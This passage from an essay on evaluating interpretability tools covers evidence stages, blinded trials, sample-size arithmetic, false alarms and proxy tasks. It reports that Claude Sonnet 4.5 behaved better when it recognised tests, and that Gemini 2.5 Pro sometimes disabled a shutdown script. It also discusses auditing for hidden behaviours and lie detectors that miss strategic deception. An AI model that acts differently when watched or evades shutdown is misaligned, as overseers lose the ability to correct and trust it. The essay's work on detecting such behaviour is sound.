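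| 3. Recovery of known structure | The tool gives the right answer where researchers know it | Real models may be harder to describe | Days or weeks to build test cases |
| 4. Planted defects, with false alarms counted | The tool separates defective models from sound ones | Natural defects may be harder to find | Training dozens of models |
| 5. Blinded search for unknown defects | Investigators find more with the tool than with the best alternative | Real users and deadlines may differ | Hundreds of investigations |
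| 6. Benefit in real work | The tool improves these users' results | Other users may not benefit | Months of professionals' time |

The effort estimates are rough. For example, comparing a saliency method with a null model takes little time, but doing the same for a sparse autoencoder may require training several more autoencoders.

A test on known structure is sound only if the model uses that structure. Zhou, Huang and Li ran five attribution methods on three networks that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA. Earlier experiments had located the short sequences, called motifs, that each protein binds. They measured how much of the motif fell inside the stretch of DNA that a method scored highest. On one network, the median overlap for a protein called CTCF was above 0.5 with every method. For two other proteins, SP1 and TBP, the overlap was usually close to zero. But SP1 binds in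 regions rich in the DNA letters G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T, so the network may have relied on the mix of letters instead of the motif, in which case even a faithful method would miss the motif.

Tests with planted defects also need models without defects, because a tool that reported a defect in every model would catch all the planted ones.

In a blinded search, investigators don't know what, if anything, is wrong with a model. Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, recommend giving everyone the same task but withholding the explanation from a randomly chosen group. They also suggest measuring how well people and the machine each do alone, since a machine that does best alone may not need a human partner. Showing that a tool is useful requires a stricter comparison, in which the group without the tool gets the best available alternative,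 such as time to question the model.

The people who judge the results should also be blinded. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) describes a study of an inherited heart disease in which biologists reviewed gene interactions found by an algorithm. The researchers mixed in middle-ranked and random interactions as negative controls, and the biologists did not know which were which.

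Natural defects are harder to score than planted ones because nobody has a complete list of the natural ones. Investigators can confirm each finding with an experiment, such as editing a prompt. Researchers can then compare how many confirmed defects each group found, but they won't know how many both groups missed.

A trial in real work might randomly assign a company's models to audit teams with or without the tool, then count the serious defects each team fixes before release.

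### Two older hierarchies

Doshi-Velez and Kim call their three levels of evaluation functionally grounded (automatic scores), human-grounded (laypeople on a simplified task) and application-grounded (real users on the real task). Fryback and Thornbury's six levels for medical imaging, from *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991), follow the path from a scan to its consequences. The six stages correspond roughly to both:

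| Stage | Doshi-Velez and Kim | Fryback and Thornbury |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the model; advantage over a null model | Functionally grounded | Technical quality of the images |
| Known structure; planted defects | Functionally grounded, or human-grounded if people read the output | Accuracy of diagnosis |
| Blinded search | Human-grounded or application-grounded | Change in the doctor's thinking |
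| Real work | Application-grounded | Change in treatment, patients' health, costs and benefits to society |

Doshi-Velez and Kim add that the evaluation should match the claim. A paper that proposes a better way to optimize an accepted kind of model can rely on automatic scores, but a paper that claims to help doctors needs an experiment with doctors, or at least one on a closely related task.

The imaging hierarchy separates steps that interpretability studies often combine. In AuditBench, some tools produced strong evidence of a hidden behavior, but the investigating agent failed to use that evidence. The medical equivalent is an accurate scan that does not change the doctor's mind. The hierarchy also covers what happens after detection, since an engineer may find a defect and be unable to fix it, or the company may release the model anyway.

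### Which stages researchers can skip

Fryback and Thornbury consider success at each level logically necessary, but not sufficient, for success at the levels above it. Lijmer, Leeflang and Bossuyt (2009), in *Proposals for a Phased Evaluation of Medical Tests*, reviewed 19 such schemes and concluded that researchers need not work through the levels in order. These views are compatible. A scan that reveals nothing about a patient can't improve treatment, but researchers can learn that a scan improves treatment without first measuring its accuracy.

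Researchers who are able to run a blinded comparison may therefore go straight to it. They can also skip the test on known structure if they have no realistic case with a known answer, and the test on planted defects if they can confirm natural ones. Lijmer and colleagues add that accuracy alone can be enough when a medical test identifies a well-defined condition that has an effective treatment. Similarly, a tool that finds mislabeled training images may not need a trial in real work, because the engineer already knows how to fix the labels. But a claim of usefulness needs either a blinded comparison or a trial in real work, since the other tests don't compare the tool with the best alternative.

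Early checks are worth running if they take much less time than the tests they might make unnecessary. Suppose that 4 of 20 tools are useful, and that a check rejects 5 percent of useful tools and 20 percent of useless ones. On average, it will reject 3.4 tools, 3.2 of them useless. If a blinded comparison takes 100 hours per tool, the check saves about 340 hours, so it is worth running on all 20 tools only if it takes less than 17 hours per tool.

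Zhou, Huang and Li advise stopping if several methods strongly disagree or do no better than random scores. This makes sense when the next step is an expensive laboratory experiment, but it is too strict as a general rule, because a strong result on the task can outweigh a failed check. For example, failing an easy check and passing a demanding test would raise a tool's chance of being useful from 20 percent to about 47 percent, using the illustrative likelihood ratios given earlier (0.25 for the failure and 14 for the pass).

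The success would still need an explanation. The check may have been flawed, or the task may not require the property that the check tested. The tool may also have helped for a reason unrelated to the information it gives about the model, such as making investigators spend longer on each case.

A sham tool can help distinguish these explanations. Researchers give a third group the tool's output for a different model, without telling the group. If this sham group does as well as the group given the real output, the benefit does not come from information about the model, and something simpler could probably provide it. If the sham group does worse, the researchers should look for a fault in the check.

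### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose that investigators find 60 percent of 50 defects with a tool, and that a second group finds about 45 percent of 50 similar defects without it. The gain is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 50 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 50) ≈ 0.099

The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −4 to 34 points, so the tool could be slightly harmful or very helpful.

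A study's power is the probability that it will produce a statistically significant result if the effect is real. To get 80 percent power for a true gain of 15 points, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 170 cases

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 to 80 percent power. With only 50 cases per group, the power is about 33 percent, and the observed gain would have to exceed about 19 points to be significant. Any significant result would therefore exaggerate a true gain of 15 points. Detecting a gain of 7.5 points takes about four times as many cases, or 690 per group.

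Using the same defects for both groups can reduce the number of defects needed. If investigators find 25 percent of the defects only with the tool and 10 percent only without it, about 120 defects are enough.

Having each investigator examine many cases increases the number of cases needed, because one investigator's results are not independent. If each investigator examines ten models and the correlation between one investigator's results is 0.1, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 320 cases per group.

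AI agents make large samples practical. In AuditBench, 16 runs on each of 56 models gave 896 runs per tool. But those models had only 14 behaviors among them, so the runs are weaker evidence of how well a tool works on new behaviors than 896 unrelated cases would be. An agent's results may also differ from a human auditor's.

Lijmer and colleagues note that trials of medical tests can require large samples because a test may benefit only some of the people who take it. Similarly, an interpretability tool can raise the detection rate only by helping investigators find defects they would otherwise miss.

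### How often an alarm is right

Even an accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms if defects are rare. Suppose that a tool catches 80 percent of defective models, wrongly flags 20 percent of sound ones, and that 5 percent of all models are defective. For 1,000 models, the expected results are:

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| No alarm | 10 | 760 | 770 |

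Only 40 of the 230 alarms, or 17 percent, are right. If half the models had been defective, as in many experiments, 80 percent would have been right. A benchmark that contains only defective models, such as the 56 in AuditBench, can't show how often a tool raises false alarms.

The tool may still be useful. Someone who followed up every alarm would examine about six models for each defect found, compared with 20 when checking models at random. But a simpler method might do better, and the ten missed defects might be the most dangerous ones.

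The tool would need a false-alarm rate of about 4 percent for half its alarms to be correct, assuming it still caught as many defects. Another option is to run a second test on the 230 flagged models. If the second test is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, 70 alarms remain, of which 32 (46 percent) are correct, but it misses eight defects that the first test caught. Two tools that use the same activations will probably share some mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

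### What sufficiency can mean

Evidence can be sufficient to support a claim that a tool is useful when the claim specifies the task, the users, the models and the alternative it is compared with, though no experiment can guarantee that the tool is useful. For example, a blinded trial might establish that a tool helps experienced engineers find more hidden triggers in a certain kind of image classifier than they would find by testing inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests defining the task by the questions an explanation should answer, how much each question matters, what form the explanation can take, and how to measure its errors.

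Different tasks also require different things of a tool. Joshi and colleagues give three examples for tools that extract features from a model's activations. A linear classifier can work even if the tool has mixed the features together, as long as the classifier can undo the mixing. Steering a model toward a concept requires the tool to separate that concept's features from all the others. Editing a single fact may require the tool to isolate each feature. Evidence that a tool works for classification may therefore not be enough to show that it works for editing.

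In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half were worded so broadly that readers could take them to mean more than the evidence supported. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes letter grades for interpretability claims. It also describes a program that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation includes the evidence on a checklist. The program could catch missing tests with little effort, but a paper can also report a test that was done badly. A single grade would also give readers less information than a list of the stages a tool has passed.

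Applying a result to other models or users requires further assumptions. Joshi and colleagues recommend drawing on transportability, the theory of when a causal effect measured in one population holds in another. Suppose that a tool adds 25 points to the detection rate for behaviors that models learned from documents, but only 5 points for behaviors learned from conversations. If a benchmark has equal numbers of both, the average gain is 15 points. If only 10 percent of the behaviors in real models resemble the first type, the expected gain is

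0.10 × 25 + 0.90 × 5 = 7 points

This calculation assumes that the gain for each type stays the same outside the benchmark and that every real behavior belongs to one of the two types. Neither assumption is certain, and tools have often done better on planted behaviors than on natural ones.

Broad testing makes such assumptions safer. Sanchez and Yu propose five tiers of evidence, one of which requires success on at least dozens of tasks. The highest tier requires people to act on a method's output and confirm a good outcome, for instance in a laboratory experiment or field trial. They illustrate the tiers with iterative random forests, a method that looks for combinations of features that recur across many decision trees. Developing this method inspired the tiers, so its success is weak evidence that they identify good methods in general. The tiers also don't explicitly require a comparison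 with the best alternative.

### The case for judging tools by tasks

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, argues that interpretability researchers should judge their work by what it achieves. They should choose a meaningful goal, or "North Star", that would help prepare for artificial general intelligence. They should then find a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress toward that goal. A proxy task is more demanding than a proxy score such as reconstruction error, because success on it should convince researchers that they are closer to the goal. The team thinks it made slow progress on sparse autoencoders in 2024 because it relied on reconstruction and sparsity rather than proxy tasks.

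One of their examples comes from an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior in existing tests had fallen to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. A team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction associated with recognizing tests from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

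This evidence is unusually relevant because it comes from a real audit. However, changing the activations may itself have caused some of the bad behavior, as Google DeepMind acknowledges. Subtracting random directions of the same size would be a useful control.

The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. They tested this explanation by stating in the prompt that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied. Neither step involved examining activations.

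### Usefulness and understanding

In the 2026 blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects that a method can be useful without providing understanding, and vice versa. Methods that examine a model's internals require more resources than black-box methods but have to beat them on the same measure. Yogesh worries that researchers will abandon work that reveals something real about a model but doesn't outperform black-box methods. Natural-language autoencoders, whose descriptions can be false, may provide neither usefulness nor understanding.

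Nanda and colleagues partly answered this objection by pointing out that a proxy task, such as looking for a hidden goal or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behavior, can test understanding. This is a good reply to anyone who claims to understand a mechanism but can't use that understanding to predict anything. But if a tool loses to a black-box method, that refutes only the claim that the tool is useful for that task, and the tool may still have revealed something true.

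Some discoveries may also take years to become useful. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their work would change the world. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do, and suggests checking for progress after about two weeks. The Sonnet 4.5 audit complicates this advice, because Lindsey's team tends to explore freely and finds objective tasks helpful mainly as a final check. The example therefore supports testing the result more than choosing the test first.

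Developers currently have to choose among partial interpretability methods, and testing them on tasks is a reasonable way to do so. Current tools fall far short of a complete account of how a model computes, which is the goal of what Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability. Its supporters argue that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures or deception, and they are right that it provides no guarantee.

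Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task supports a wider claim only if the evidence rules out explanations under which the tool would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. Their example is the poor performance of sparse-autoencoder probes on unfamiliar texts. Researchers discovered this failure by testing the probes on a task, which supports the pragmatic approach. But theory can help researchers decide which differences between the proxy and the real goal to test before a tool fails in use.

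### When the test becomes the target

Any proxy task can lose its value once developers start optimizing for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognizes only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie. This detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to look regularly for ways a task could diverge from the goal and to change the task if it does, but this works only if someone notices the divergence.

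Chance can mislead developers even if nobody tries to exploit the test. If researchers test 20 tools in separate trials and none is better than the best alternative, the probability that at least one shows a statistically significant benefit is about 40 percent. Retesting the apparent winner on new cases would reduce its chance of a false success to about 2.5 percent.

Fresh cases also help with Goodhart's law. A separate team can create defects by several training methods, keep them secret until the trial, and replace them afterward. If a tool's advantage is much smaller on the new defects than on equally difficult old ones, its developers have probably fitted it to the benchmark. These artificial defects can still differ from those in real models, so evaluators also need to add natural defects as auditors confirm them.
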